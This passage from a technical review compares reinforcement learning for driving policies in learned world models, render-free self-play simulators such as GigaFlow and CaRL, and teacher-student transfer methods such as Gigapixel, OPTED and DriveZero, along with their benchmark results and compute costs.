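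The example also explains why so many driving systems keep an imitation term. CoPhy uses one with a weight of 0.2, and IRL-VLA's result depended on the weight it chose. But an imitation term only slows exploitation. AD-R1 also trains with one, and its policy still got worse with an optimistic world model. A stronger term would have protected the policy better, but would also have held back any real improvement.

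#### How experimenters detect it

The basic check is to keep a second measure of quality out of training and track it alongside the learned score during the run. If the learned score rises while the second measure falls, the policy is exploiting the reward model. NAVSIM's exact scorer can serve as the second measure, and Yan and colleagues used it to find the fall to 85.3. They report its score only at the end of training, however, so it is unclear when the policy began to get worse or whether stopping earlier would have helped.

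The second measure can fall even when the policy hasn't exploited an error in the learned model. ReCogDrive trained its policy on NAVSIM's exact score, and the policy still got worse when the imitation term was too weak. Telling the two causes apart requires a matching run with the exact score as the reward.

The reward may also leave something out. When Yan and colleagues removed the terms for progress and speed from AD-R1's reward, PDMS fell to 76.8 and the collision rate rose from 1.6% to 2.0%. Removing the term for a level road surface gave a PDMS of 87.6, below the starting policy's score. Both results could occur even if the world model were accurate, because the reward no longer covered part of what the benchmark measures.

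Other checks test the learned model itself. Guo and colleagues replayed real failures in the model, which directly measures its optimism. Xiaomi compared how its simulator and its road tests ranked six versions of a policy. The rankings correlated at 0.88 for dangerous lane changes and 0.84 for late braking, which is encouraging, though six versions are few. The comparison also provides little evidence about a policy that has since trained inside the simulator, because training may have taught it to exploit errors that the six versions never encountered. The comparison has to be repeated after training, with the new policy on a real road or in a simulator built by a different method.

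## Do fast simulators without realistic images remove the need for world models?

Fast simulators without realistic images largely remove the need for world models in learning how to drive. Policies have trained for billions of steps in simulators that show traffic as boxes on a map, and the best now outscore recorded human driving on the nuPlan benchmark. Since June 2026, three systems have transferred this skill to camera-based models without training them inside a world model, but much of the skill is lost in the transfer. In one case, a teacher that scored 64.8 produced students that scored 41.8 and 37.1.

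The approach splits training into two stages. Reinforcement learning needs billions of steps but no images, so it first trains a small privileged teacher in a render-free simulator. The teacher then supplies targets for a camera-based student, which needs images but can learn by imitation from far fewer steps.

### Learning to drive among boxes

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) took simulation without rendered images furthest in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, GigaFlow, runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each world. One six-million-parameter network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, an arrangement called self-play. The reward weights vary at random between road users, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. When controlling a road user, the network receives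 only that user's reward weights, so it has to learn to cope with the others without information about their intentions.

Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about a trillion steps, in under ten days. That is roughly 1.2 million steps a second, compared with about 190 samples a second for CLEAR in CARLA. In a test where several motorway lanes merge into one, the cars still left their lanes and crashed after 100 million training steps, the size of CLEAR's whole run, and merged reliably only after 100 billion. CLEAR could manage with fewer steps because it started from a policy that could already drive.

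GigaFlow's policy beat the best earlier results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator built on recordings from Waymo, without training on any of them. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blame nine on faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four on replayed pedestrians who walked into the car, and two on other vehicles that ran red lights.

They also report an average of three million kilometres between incidents, several times the distance between police-reported crashes for human drivers in the United States. But every other road user in that test was a copy of the same policy with its settings adjusted for safety, so the figure is a poor guide to how safely the policy would drive among people.

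Academic groups now have a fast simulator of their own. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulator that trains policies at about 300,000 steps a second on one GPU. Agents learn to reach 80% of their goals in about four minutes, compared with two days in Nocturne, an earlier simulator from the same line of work. At its release in December 2025, PufferDrive didn't support traffic lights or overpasses. Speed alone doesn't guarantee GigaFlow's results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce them with PufferDrive, but the resulting policies did not drive as well.

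#### CaRL and the simple reward

A simulator can be slow even without camera images. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in CARLA on bird's-eye maps drawn from exact positions. Even after they rewrote parts of the benchmark software to speed it up, 300 million samples took a week on eight GPUs, or about 500 samples a second. GigaFlow is fast because it runs thousands of worlds at once on each GPU.

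CaRL's main contribution is the reward that CLEAR later adopted, which gives points only for progress along the route. An older reward added separate terms for speed, position and heading. When Jaeger and colleagues used four times as much data per update, the driving score fell from 34 to 2 with the older reward and rose from 21 to 38 with CaRL's. The older reward also gave policies points for driving at the correct speed while they stood still at a red light, so some learned to wait through the green light for the next red. A policy can therefore exploit a badly designed reward even in a simulator with exact positions.

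CaRL scored 64 on longest6 v2 after training on 300 million samples. CLEAR scored 39.9 on the same benchmark with the same reward, but it drove from camera images and trained on a third as many samples.

CaRL also reports a direct comparison with Think2Drive, a world-model method that learns in imagination from the same kind of bird's-eye input. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Think2Drive, and it scored only 7. The setup favoured CaRL, because the team wrote its own version of Think2Drive and gave CaRL about 30 times as many samples as earlier work had used. Still, the result suggests that the main benefit of a latent world model, saving simulator steps, matters less when the simulator is fast.

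#### Enough maps, and a little human driving

Self-play policies need variety in their surroundings. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports how often policies trained on different numbers of maps caused a collision in rule-based traffic. The rate fell from 42.8% with 10 maps to 28.9% with 100, 5.8% with 1,000 and 3.2% with 10,000. It was 3.8% with 50,000, so the benefit had levelled off. Eight maps were enough for GigaFlow, but these had 136 kilometres of road in total, and the simulator randomly stretched, skewed and mirrored them.

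Policies trained only against copies of themselves may also develop habits that people don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. A little human data seems to help. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of recorded driving cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8%, but adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%.

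### Gigapixel: a student that practises in a box world

Gigapixel (Rowe et al., June 2026) adds a simple camera view to PufferDrive, drawing vehicles as plain blue boxes, lanes as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. On one GPU it produces about 50,000 agent steps a second, and its faster rendering method is roughly 1,000 times as fast as HUGSIM's 3DGS renderer. With a large policy, running and updating the network takes most of the time, so a faster renderer would save little.

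The training has three stages:

1. A small teacher learns by self-play from exact positions, in a reimplementation of GigaFlow's method. It takes 25 billion steps in scenes from nuPlan.
2. The student learns by DAgger in the box world, where copies of it drive all the vehicles. At each labelled moment, the software copies the whole scene and lets the teacher drive the copy for four seconds. The teacher's path becomes the student's target, unless it contains a collision or leaves the road.
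3. The student adapts to real photographs, each paired with a box-world drawing of the same moment.

In the last stage, the part of the network that plans stays frozen and only the part that processes images changes. If E_real and E_box are the features computed from the photograph and the drawing, the loss is

L = L_plan + λ·|E_real − E_box|².

L_plan is the difference between the plans that the two versions produce. The network learns to turn a photograph into features that its planner can already use, so it needs no recording of a human driver's actions.

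DAgger makes the second stage practical. In a test with a smaller network, it reached a given driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning on the same images.

Rowe and colleagues used a planner called DrivoR, which proposes 64 trajectories and picks one. They compared their version on HUGSIM with the same planner trained on human trajectories, with and without extra recovery scenes from a simulated dataset called SimScale:

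| Training of DrivoR | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average HD-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human trajectories | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Human trajectories and SimScale | 64.8 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 25.8 | 38.1 |
| Gigapixel | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |

Gigapixel's lead of 0.4 points over the SimScale version is too small to mean much on 345 scenes. Its lead over plain imitation comes almost entirely from the medium level, and it does much worse at the extreme level, where other cars try to cause collisions. Rowe and colleagues found that the imitation-trained planner drives fast and often outruns these cars, while Gigapixel's planner gives way and gets stuck. The imitation-trained planner's average speed when it collides is 5.3 metres per second, compared with 2.0 for Gigapixel's planner.

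The effect of closed-loop training is clearer in a simpler version of DrivoR that outputs a single trajectory. Its HD-Score rose from 20.7 when trained on human trajectories to 33.2 when trained with Gigapixel. Replacing DAgger with plain behavior cloning in the box world lowered the score to 18.6, and letting the student drive only one car during DAgger lowered it to 30.1. The score fell to 18.5 when the last stage matched the plans but not the features.

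On navhard, the full planner had a combined score of 50.1, compared with 48.3 for the imitation-trained version. The full planner scored lower on the ordinary first-stage scenes (77.8 against 80.9) but higher in the second stage, which tests recovery (63.5 against 59.4). A policy that has practised correcting its own mistakes should show this pattern.

Gigapixel's full planner does contain a learned scorer, a network that picks one of the 64 trajectories. It learned from scores that nuPlan's simulator assigned to trajectories in recorded scenes, much as in Hydra-MDP. The single-trajectory version, which lacks this scorer, reached only 29.5 on navhard. Here the box world replaced the world model but not the learned scoring of plans.

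### OPTED: a teacher beside a realistic simulator

Gigapixel's student first drives on realistic images during testing. OPTED (Da Col et al., September 2026) starts with a student that has already learned from human driving and lets it drive in 3DGS reconstructions of real streets.

The teacher trains with PPO in PufferDrive and then stays fixed. The student drives in AlpaSim, and after each step the software copies the positions of the car and the traffic into PufferDrive. The teacher drives on from there for a few seconds, which requires no rendering, and its path becomes the student's target. If w₁ to w_H are the points of the student's plan and w*₁ to w*_H those of the teacher's path, the loss is

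loss = Σₖ αₖ·|wₖ − w*ₖ|.

The weights αₖ emphasise the points that determine how the car moves next. The realistic simulator therefore only has to render the student's drives, not the teacher's trial and error.

#### Two students, and a rival without a teacher

Da Col and colleagues tried this on two existing models. LTFv6 is a recent version of the LTF baseline, and VaVAM builds on a network first trained to generate driving video. They also tested RoaD, a rival method that needs no teacher. RoaD samples several plans from the policy, carries out the one closest to the human driver's path, and trains the policy to repeat it. Neither LTFv6 nor VaVAM can produce several plans, so the team used only RoaD's recovery mode, which steers the car back to the recorded path over two seconds whenever its plan strays more than three metres from that path.

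AlpaSim's scene score gives full marks for covering 80% of the recorded route. The score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, or strays out of a four-metre corridor around the human driver's path.

| Extra training | LTFv6 scene score | LTFv6 at-fault collisions | VaVAM scene score | VaVAM at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 10.2% | 3.9 | 18.6% |
| Cloning on the rendered scenes | 12.8 | 26.0% | 25.2 | 12.8% |
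| RoaD's recovery mode | 32.9 | 17.1% | 30.7 | 11.0% |
| OPTED | 41.8 | 23.4% | 37.1 | 13.5% |

OPTED has the highest scene score for both models, but its closed-loop training accounts for only about a third of VaVAM's improvement. Cloning alone raised VaVAM's score from 3.9 to 25.2 by adapting it to AlpaSim's images and scenes, and closed-loop training added the other 12 points.

For LTFv6, the share of scenes with an at-fault collision more than doubled. Da Col and colleagues point out that a run stops counting after its first failure, so a car that stays on the road for longer has more time to hit something. They say the distance between collisions was about the same as before. So OPTED taught LTFv6 to stay on the road but not to avoid other vehicles. When collisions and road departures are counted together, LTFv6 drove 0.43 kilometres per infraction with OPTED, barely more than the 0.42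 with RoaD's recovery mode.

The controller that converts plans into steering also had a surprisingly large effect. VaVAM doesn't receive the car's current speed, and at motorway speeds it often plans to go much slower than the car is moving. AlpaSim's standard controller turned these plans into violent swerves. Limiting the combined braking and cornering force raised the trained VaVAM's score from 37.1 to 50.6, a larger gain than OPTED's closed-loop training had achieved over cloning.

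#### The thousandfold saving

In a separate experiment, Da Col and colleagues compared OPTED with direct reinforcement learning. They used students that receive exact positions and maps, because running reinforcement learning to completion on camera images would have taken too much compute. OPTED reached 95% of the teacher's score after 6,800 episodes, while reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million, about 900 times as many.

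This figure leaves out the teacher's training, which took 22 million episodes. The method moves nearly all of the practice into a simulator, where it takes little compute, and lets several students share one teacher, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of practice. The ratio could also be quite different for camera-based students, which have to infer from images what the teacher receives directly.

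The student trained with reinforcement learning also drove slightly farther per infraction, averaging 3.47 kilometres, compared with 3.17 for the teacher and 2.86 for OPTED's student, which could only imitate the teacher.

A teacher with a high score can still be a poor one to learn from. Two alternative teachers that remembered earlier moments had higher scene scores than the one the team chose, but their students retained only 56% and 66% of their teachers' distance per infraction, compared with 90% for the chosen teacher's student. The students received input only from the current moment, so they couldn't reproduce decisions that depended on earlier moments.

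The chosen teacher scored 64.8 in AlpaSim, even though it had exact positions. A better teacher would leave the students more room to improve, and Da Col and colleagues suggest training one at GigaFlow's scale.

### DriveZero: a student that never enters a simulator

*DriveZero* (Xiaomi, September 2026) describes a larger teacher and a simpler transfer. The teacher, DriveRL, trained with PPO for about 21 hours on 96 GPUs, in up to 196,608 parallel worlds. These worlds start from about 920,000 recorded nuPlan scenes, and the other vehicles mostly follow the recording or the Intelligent Driver Model. As in CaRL, the reward multiplies its quality terms, and serious faults end the episode.

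On three nuPlan test sets where the other traffic moves as recorded, DriveRL scored 95.2, 90.0 and 94.5, while replaying the human's drive scored 93.5, 86.0 and 94.0. DriveRL's lead is much larger when the traffic reacts, but that comparison is unfair to the human because a replayed drive can't respond when other cars deviate from the recording.

The camera-based planner, DriveZero, learns from recorded images. For each image, the teacher starts from the recorded positions and drives for a few seconds, and the planner learns to propose the same path. A scoring network then picks among 64 proposals, as in Gigapixel. This stage is open-loop because the planner never acts during training, even though the teacher learned in a closed loop.

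Replacing human trajectories with the teacher's did not help by itself. In a test with a smaller image network, PDMS on navtest was 93.9 with human trajectories and 93.6 with the teacher's. It rose to 94.4 when the team also changed the destination and used the teacher's trajectory to the new one. The teacher's main advantage over recordings in this set-up seems to be that it can produce left, right and straight routes from the same junction, while a recording contains only the route the driver took.

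The full planner scored 94.8, the same as the human driver, and 95.3 with 237,000 extra SimScale scenes. The human has perfect scores for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and loses points almost entirely on progress. The planner with SimScale gets a higher total because it makes more progress, at 92.5 against 87.5, which outweighs its slightly lower scores for collisions (99.2) and time to collision (97.3).

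Xiaomi reported the same PDMS of 95.3 in November for a planner that uses features from its video world model. The planners differ in too many ways for a proper comparison, but reaching that score evidently does not require a world model.

DriveZero's student learned only from recorded positions, while Gigapixel's learned from its own mistakes. On navhard without SimScale, DriveZero scored higher than Gigapixel in the first stage (84.1 against 77.8) but lower in the recovery stage (60.8 against 63.5). DriveZero's stronger image network probably explains its first-stage lead. Its lower recovery score despite that advantage suggests that learning from its own mistakes helps a student recover.

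SimScale's scenes closed this gap, raising DriveZero's recovery score to 69.1 and its HD-Score on HUGSIM from 39.4 to 46.6, well above Gigapixel's 38.5. But SimScale's images come from photorealistic reconstructions of real streets. The best result from a render-free teacher therefore still relied on realistic rendering to give the student images of the road from places the human driver never went.

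Other groups are trying variations on the same idea. *TerraTransfer* (2026) also avoids human demonstrations, and according to Da Col and colleagues, its student likewise learns from recorded states, never from its own rollouts. *Pictura* (2026) drops the separate teacher and runs self-play directly on simple perspective drawings. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) notes that such a policy still needs another stage of training before it can use real camera images.

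### What maps and boxes leave out

All these systems need recordings or maps that someone has already labelled. DriveRL and Gigapixel's teacher both learned from nuPlan's labelled scenes, and OPTED needs a detailed map of every street where the student practises. Gigapixel's last stage needs a matching drawing for every photograph. Rowe and colleagues call this practical on NAVSIM but harder with raw recordings. Learned reward models also depend on labels.

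#### Pedestrians that only the teacher knows about

A privileged teacher also uses information that the student can't have. Suppose one parked van in 20 hides a pedestrian who is about to step out. The teacher is given the pedestrian's position, so it plans to cover 8 metres near that van and 20 metres near each of the others. The student's camera images are the same in all 20 cases. With OPTED's loss, the best single prediction is the median of the teacher's distances, which is 20 metres, so the student learns to drive past every van without slowing down. A squared-error loss would give the average, 19.4 metres, which is hardly safer.

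With reinforcement learning on the student's own images, the policy would hit a pedestrian at one van in 20, and a large enough penalty would teach it to slow down near every van. The student wouldn't learn this from DAgger, because the teacher's labels don't include how bad a mistake would be.

The usual remedy is to limit what the teacher knows. A teacher that knows less will drive more slowly past parked vans, and its student can copy that. GigaFlow hides some of the surroundings from its policy, which forces the policy to learn caution. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), which improves SimLingo with an expert in CARLA, matches the expert's field of view to the student's. OPTED's teacher has no such restriction, which Da Col and colleagues name as something to fix.

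#### Objects without a box

A simulator that represents the world as boxes and lines leaves some things out. Rowe and colleagues list debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting. A box also has no brake lights or indicators, and it can't represent a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The teacher never encounters any of these, so it can't teach the student to handle them.

Gigapixel's adaptation stage could even make the problem worse. If a mattress lies on the road and nobody has labelled it, the matching drawing shows an empty road. The loss then trains the image network to produce the features of an empty road from a photograph with a mattress in it. One unlabelled mattress would have little effect, but the training consistently pushes the network to ignore whatever the labels leave out.

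### Where a video world model could still help

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest combining large-scale self-play with learned simulation of camera images. OPTED is a natural place to do this because its student needs realistic images, but not many. Two passes through 1,669 scenes of 20 seconds come to about 670,000 steps, compared with 100 million for CLEAR. A slow image generator is much more practical at that scale than for training a policy to drive from scratch.

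A video model such as Xiaomi's or XPeng's could replace 3DGS in this loop without changing the teacher, because the video model and the teacher both work from the road layout and the vehicles' positions. This would help most away from the recorded path. AlpaSim stops scoring when the car leaves its four-metre corridor, because the images become unreliable beyond it, so a student trained there gets little practice at recovering from large errors. A video model could provide the views outside the corridor if its images stay consistent with the map.

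A generator could also make the boxes look more varied. The teacher would receive an ordinary static obstacle, while the student's image would show a mattress, a fallen branch or an overturned trailer in the same place. The teacher's path around the obstacle would then be correct for the image, and the student would learn to avoid unfamiliar shapes on the road. The same method could add rain, glare or darkness, although a teacher whose input doesn't include the rain won't slow down for it.

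To learn to handle hidden pedestrians, the student needs reinforcement learning on camera images, in a short final stage after it has learned most of its driving from the teacher. As in Xiaomi's training loop, the generator would only draw the scene, while the simulator would track the pedestrian behind the van and apply the penalty. This arrangement would still not teach the student to respond to the police officer, because neither the teacher nor the reward rules include any information about what the officer's gesture means.

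## How do costs and sample efficiency compare, and how large are the models trained?

Training inside a world model saves compute only if an imagined step uses less than the simulator step it replaces. Latent world models can easily meet this condition, but video world models often don't. In the latest systems from Xiaomi and XPeng, generating the next images for seven cameras takes roughly two to three seconds of chip time, far longer than rendering one image per camera with 3DGS. Reinforcement learning also usually updates only a small part of a large driving model.

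### Counting the whole cost

The same sum applies to every approach:

total cost = data + environment + steps × cost per step + policy updates.

"Data" covers recording, mapping and labelling. "Environment" covers building whatever the policy trains in, which may mean training a world model or reward model, or reconstructing streets. The cost per step includes producing the next situation and running the policy on it.

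A team incurs the first two terms once and can spread them over many versions of its policy. Suppose a team already has a working simulator that uses 5,000 GPU-hours per policy version, while a world model would take 20,000 GPU-hours to train and then use 1,000 per version. Policy updates take another 1,000 per version either way. These figures are invented, but their scale is realistic. The last column adds 2,000 GPU-hours per version for retraining the world model on each new policy's mistakes.

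| Policy versions | Existing simulator | World model, trained once | World model, refreshed each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 22,000 | 24,000 |
| 5 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| 20 | 120,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |

The break-even point is the GPU-hours used for the world model divided by the GPU-hours saved per version, which gives 20,000/4,000 = 5 versions without refreshing and 20,000/2,000 = 10 with it. If refreshing took 4,000 GPU-hours per version, it would cancel the saving and the world model would never break even. Refreshing is also the best-supported protection against a policy that exploits the model's errors, so leaving it out of the calculation makes world models look better than they are.

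In DreamerAD, preparing the world model and reward network took about 97% of the GPU-days, so training a second policy in the same world model would add only about 3% to the total.

A world model cannot save compute over any number of versions if each of its steps takes more compute than a simulator step. This applies to NVIDIA's video world model, which needs much more compute than a reconstruction-based simulator, according to Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026) in *NVIDIA OmniDreams*. They favor it because it needs only an opening image and a map with the positions of the road users, while a 3DGS simulator needs synchronized recordings from several cameras and a separate reconstruction for every scene. OmniDreams therefore makes most sense for a team that wants many different scenes and relatively few steps in each.

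### What the video models cost

The three latest video world models all build on existing general video models. NVIDIA's OmniDreams has 2 billion parameters, starts from the company's Cosmos model and was trained on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. Xiaomi and XPeng both build on Wan2.2, an open model with 5 billion parameters. Xiaomi trained on 5.4 million driving clips of up to 5.8 seconds each, or at most 8,700 hours, plus robot and general video. XPeng says only that it used twice as much data as for version 1.0.

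The companies describe their training stages in detail but don't publish GPU-hours for them, so the compute used to run the environment is unknown for the systems where it is probably largest.

The compute needed to run them is better documented. The table shows how much chip time each system needs to give the policy new images once, and how much it would need to do so a million times.

| System | Cameras | Chips | Video produced per response | Chip-seconds per response | Chip-hours per million |
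|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDreams | 1 | 1 GB300 | 8 frames | 0.12 | 33 |
| OmniDreams | 4 | 1 GB300 | 16 frames | 1.3 | 360 |
| OmniDreams | 4 | 16 GB300s | 16 frames | 2.4 | 670 |
| Xiaomi | 7 | 1 H20 | About 8 frames | 1.7 | 480 |
| X-World 1.6 | 7 | 4 M810Es | 1 frame | 3.1 | 870 |

The table can't rank the systems, because the chips differ greatly in speed and Xiaomi's figure covers only the main network, not the decoding that turns its output into images. But it does show roughly how much compute they need. Generating images for a run as long as CLEAR's, with 100 million samples, would take OmniDreams about 36,000 GPU-hours with four cameras. CLEAR's whole run in CARLA took 5,800 GPU-hours, mostly on much older chips and with one camera. OPTED's student needed only about 670,000 steps in its realistic simulator, which would take OmniDreams roughly 240 GPU-hours at the same rate.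 Generated video is therefore practical for a short final stage of training, but much less so for learning to drive by trial and error.

With four cameras, OmniDreams generates 12 frames a second per camera on one GPU and 105 on 16 GPUs. The larger set-up is almost nine times as fast but uses nearly twice as much GPU time per frame. A person testing a policy interactively needs that speed. Reinforcement learning can run many drives in parallel, so giving each drive its own GPU generates more frames in total from the same hardware.

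Running many drives at once can slow each one down. XPeng serves 12 drives at once on four accelerators, and each drive waits about nine seconds on average for its next frame, so a 200-frame drive takes about half an hour. This is partly because X-World regenerates a block of frames after every action. OmniDreams generates each block only once, which takes less compute, but its four-camera version gives the policy new images only about twice per second of driving.

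### Where the speed comes from

A video diffusion model runs its whole network once for each refinement step, and distillation trains it to use only a few steps. OmniDreams and Xiaomi's model use two, and X-World uses four.

None of the three reports isolates the speedup from distillation, but OmniDreams' timings allow an estimate. With one camera, the two refinement steps take 84 of the 118 milliseconds per block, and encoding and decoding take the other 34. If the original model needed 50 steps, a typical number, each block would have taken about 2.1 seconds, so distillation would have made it about 18 times as fast. DreamerAD, which works on features, cut its steps from 100 to one and measured a speedup of roughly 70 times.

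Distillation didn't visibly harm OmniDreams' video. Basant and colleagues measured its quality with FVD, the video counterpart of FID, where lower is better. FVD was 31.7 for the many-step version that generates frames in order and 24.8 after distillation, an improvement due partly to the hand-picked set of 58,000 clips used for distillation. But the 24.8 was measured with the original decoder, while the speeds in the table were measured with a faster one that raises FVD to 45.4. Switching decoders had a smaller effect on a vehicle detector, whose precision on the generated video fell from 0.400 to 0.376. It is unclear which measure matters more for training a policy.

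*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* compares three ways of relating the parts of a seven-camera video to one another. The slowest compares every image patch with every patch in every other frame and camera. Xiaomi's version alternates between comparing moments within one camera and comparing cameras at one moment, and it replaces most of the comparisons over time with a running summary. This made generation 3.7 times as fast, and the running summary raised FID only from 37.2 to 38.1.

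XPeng roughly doubled the number of frames per second through software, using faster low-level code and reusing earlier results, according to *X-World 1.6*. The system skips about 45% of the network's blocks, reusing their previous output when the inputs have barely changed since the last request.

### A hundredfold speed-up without pixels

Latent world models avoid generating images, but some are slow too. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AD-E2E-JEPA*, timed several on the same task. Each model had to predict the outcomes of 256 candidate trajectories for one scene, with each trajectory eight frames (four seconds) long. On one A100 GPU, two existing models took 92 and 101 seconds, and the new model took 0.8 seconds.

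All three use a frozen image network that represents each image as a grid of patches, with 1,024 numbers per patch. AD-E2E-JEPA adds a small trained network that merges these into one sixteenth as many patches, with 256 numbers each. The prediction network compares every patch with every other, so 16 times fewer patches means 256 times fewer comparisons within a frame. Other parts of the computation shrink less, so the total gain is closer to 100-fold.

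The small network could compress every image into the same features, which would make prediction trivially accurate but useless. Zhu and colleagues prevent this with an extra training term that forces the features of different images to spread out.

To test the model, they gave it the real image from four seconds later as a goal and let it choose the trajectory whose predicted features came closest:

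chosen trajectory = the one with the smallest |z_goal − z_predicted|².

A car on the road has no image of its future, so this tests the world model and not a usable driving system. The team trained no policy for it and used no reinforcement learning.

| World model | Time per scene | EPDMS | Human's trajectory ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.7 s | 48.3 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | 91.8 s | 68.3 | 40% |
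| JEPA-WM | 101.0 s | 74.2 | 45% |
| AD-E2E-JEPA | 0.8 s | 76.6 | 27% |

The new model's 2.4-point lead over JEPA-WM means little because the test covered only 100 scenes, and the new model identified the human's trajectory less often than JEPA-WM did. Unlike LeWM, the other fast model, it kept most of the slow models' quality.

The 256 trajectories contain 2,048 predicted frames, so each frame takes about 0.4 milliseconds. A million frames would take less than seven minutes on one GPU, compared with hundreds of chip-hours for multi-camera video. At that speed, the world model uses very little of the total compute, and most goes to running and updating the policy. Training the world model also took little compute, from 20 GPU-hours on 10 hours of driving to about 390 GPU-hours on 70 hours, excluding the original training of the frozen image network.

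### Three kinds of sample efficiency

Papers call a method sample-efficient when it needs less real driving, fewer simulator steps, or less computation. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

GigaFlow used no recorded human driving but took about a trillion simulator steps, some 10,000 times as many as CLEAR, which puts it among the least efficient systems in the field by step count. Yet its training took at most 1,920 GPU-hours, a third of what CLEAR used, because its network is small and processes no images. OmniDreams, by contrast, was trained on 21,500 hours of driving, after which a policy can practise in it without any new driving.

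Several studies did run controlled comparisons, each for one meaning of the term:

| Comparison | What it measured | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAW, with and without a world model | Real practice by a robot arm | 11.6 points more success from the same number of real attempts | The world model's computation |
| Self-play on 100 maps, with and without human data | Recorded driving | 30 minutes of data cut at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8% | The data needed to build the maps |
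| AD-E2E-JEPA, 10 or 70 hours of video | Recorded driving | EPDMS of 64.9 or 67.3 on the full test set | Any effect on a trained policy |
| OPTED and direct reinforcement learning | Simulator episodes | About 900 times fewer for the student | The teacher's 22 million episodes |
| Gigapixel's DAgger and reinforcement learning | Simulator steps | About 3,000 times fewer for the student | The teacher's 25 billion steps |
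| AD-E2E-JEPA and JEPA-WM | Computation per decision | More than 100 times faster | The training of a policy |

The VLAW result is the clearest evidence that a world model can reduce the need for real experience, but it comes from a robot arm. The closest equivalent for driving is DreamerAD's reward network, which performed almost as well when trained on a fifth of the labelled data. This reduces the labelling needed, but not the amount of real driving.

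The two largest savings, from OPTED and Gigapixel, come from using a teacher rather than a world model. Both figures include only the student's practice, not the teacher's training.

None of these studies trains the same policy to the same score in two environments and compares the total resources used. Raw2Drive's training with world models took about 1,500 GPU-hours and CLEAR's training took 5,800, but they used different chips and reached different scores. CLEAR began with a large pretrained model and reached a driving score of 87 on Bench2Drive, compared with 71 for Raw2Drive. CaRL and Think2Drive were compared on the same benchmark, but CaRL trained on far more samples than earlier work had used. It is plausible that latent world models reduce the total resources needed for reinforcement learning in driving, but this is still untested.

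### How much of a large model does reinforcement learning change?

A billion-parameter driving model "trained with reinforcement learning" may have kept nearly all of its parameters fixed.

| System | Size of the driving model | What reinforcement learning updated |
|---|---|---|
| GigaFlow | 6 million parameters | The whole network |
| CLEAR | About 1 billion | A small network that corrects the plan |
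| ReCogDrive | 8 billion, plus a planner | The planner |
| Xiaomi's policy | Not stated | The network that generates actions, and a value network |
| XPeng's policy | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

CLEAR's model consists mainly of a vision encoder with 300 million parameters and a language model with 500 million. Shi and colleagues froze both during reinforcement learning because they lacked the compute to train them, and also switched off the model's text output. In the earlier imitation stage, they adapted the language model only with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes such partial training as the usual way to adapt a large pretrained model to driving.

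Freezing the large network saves considerable memory and computation. With the common Adam optimizer, a trained parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory, for the weight, its gradient and running averages, while a frozen one takes about 2. A model with 10 billion parameters therefore needs about 160 GB if everything is trained, twice the memory of an H100, and 20 GB if everything is frozen. If PPO goes over each batch three times, updating all the parameters takes about as much arithmetic as nine forward passes per sample, in addition to the pass that chose the action. With a frozen network, the system can store the features from that first pass and train only the small network on top.

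Freezing the model also limits what reinforcement learning can teach, because CLEAR's correction network receives only the frozen model's features and plan. If those features don't distinguish a cyclist from a signpost, the policy can't learn to treat them differently. It can still learn to brake earlier for things the model already recognises.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are the most obvious candidates for a fuller update. They are VLAs that write out their reasoning and a planned trajectory, and Alpamayo 1.5 has about 10 billion parameters. According to NVIDIA's technical report, the first version was trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded sound reasoning and trajectories that agree with it. The reinforcement learning stage scores the model's answers to recorded scenes, so it isn't strictly closed-loop training. Basant and colleagues connected Alpamayo to OmniDreams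 in a closed loop, but they used it to evaluate the model, not to train it.

Their report also gives a reason to doubt that model size matters most. They turned OmniDreams into a driving policy by training it to predict trajectories as well as video. This policy, with about 2 billion parameters and no reinforcement learning, collided in 4.2% of 574 reconstructed scenes, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5. Most of the difference comes from collisions from behind, which occurred in 5.3% of scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 3.0% for the OmniDreams policy. These collisions depend heavily on how the simulated traffic behaves. Frontal collision rates were almost equal, at 0.9% and 1.0%.

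XPeng may have gone further than NVIDIA. It uses X-World for online reinforcement learning of its in-house VLA, but it has not published the VLA's size or which parts the training changes. So among these systems, there is no documented case of closed-loop reinforcement learning updating an entire driving model of several billion parameters.

XPeng does describe using reinforcement learning to train one multi-billion-parameter network, its world model, which it rewards for following the requested motion. This requires three versions of the model: the one being trained, an older one that produced the videos, and a fixed reference that limits how far the trained one can drift. XPeng kept the computation manageable by processing all the blocks of a video in one pass instead of one after another. A similar saving would be harder to achieve for a driving policy, because each decision depends on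 images that don't exist until the policy has made the previous one.

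## Do the gains carry over to other benchmarks and to real roads?

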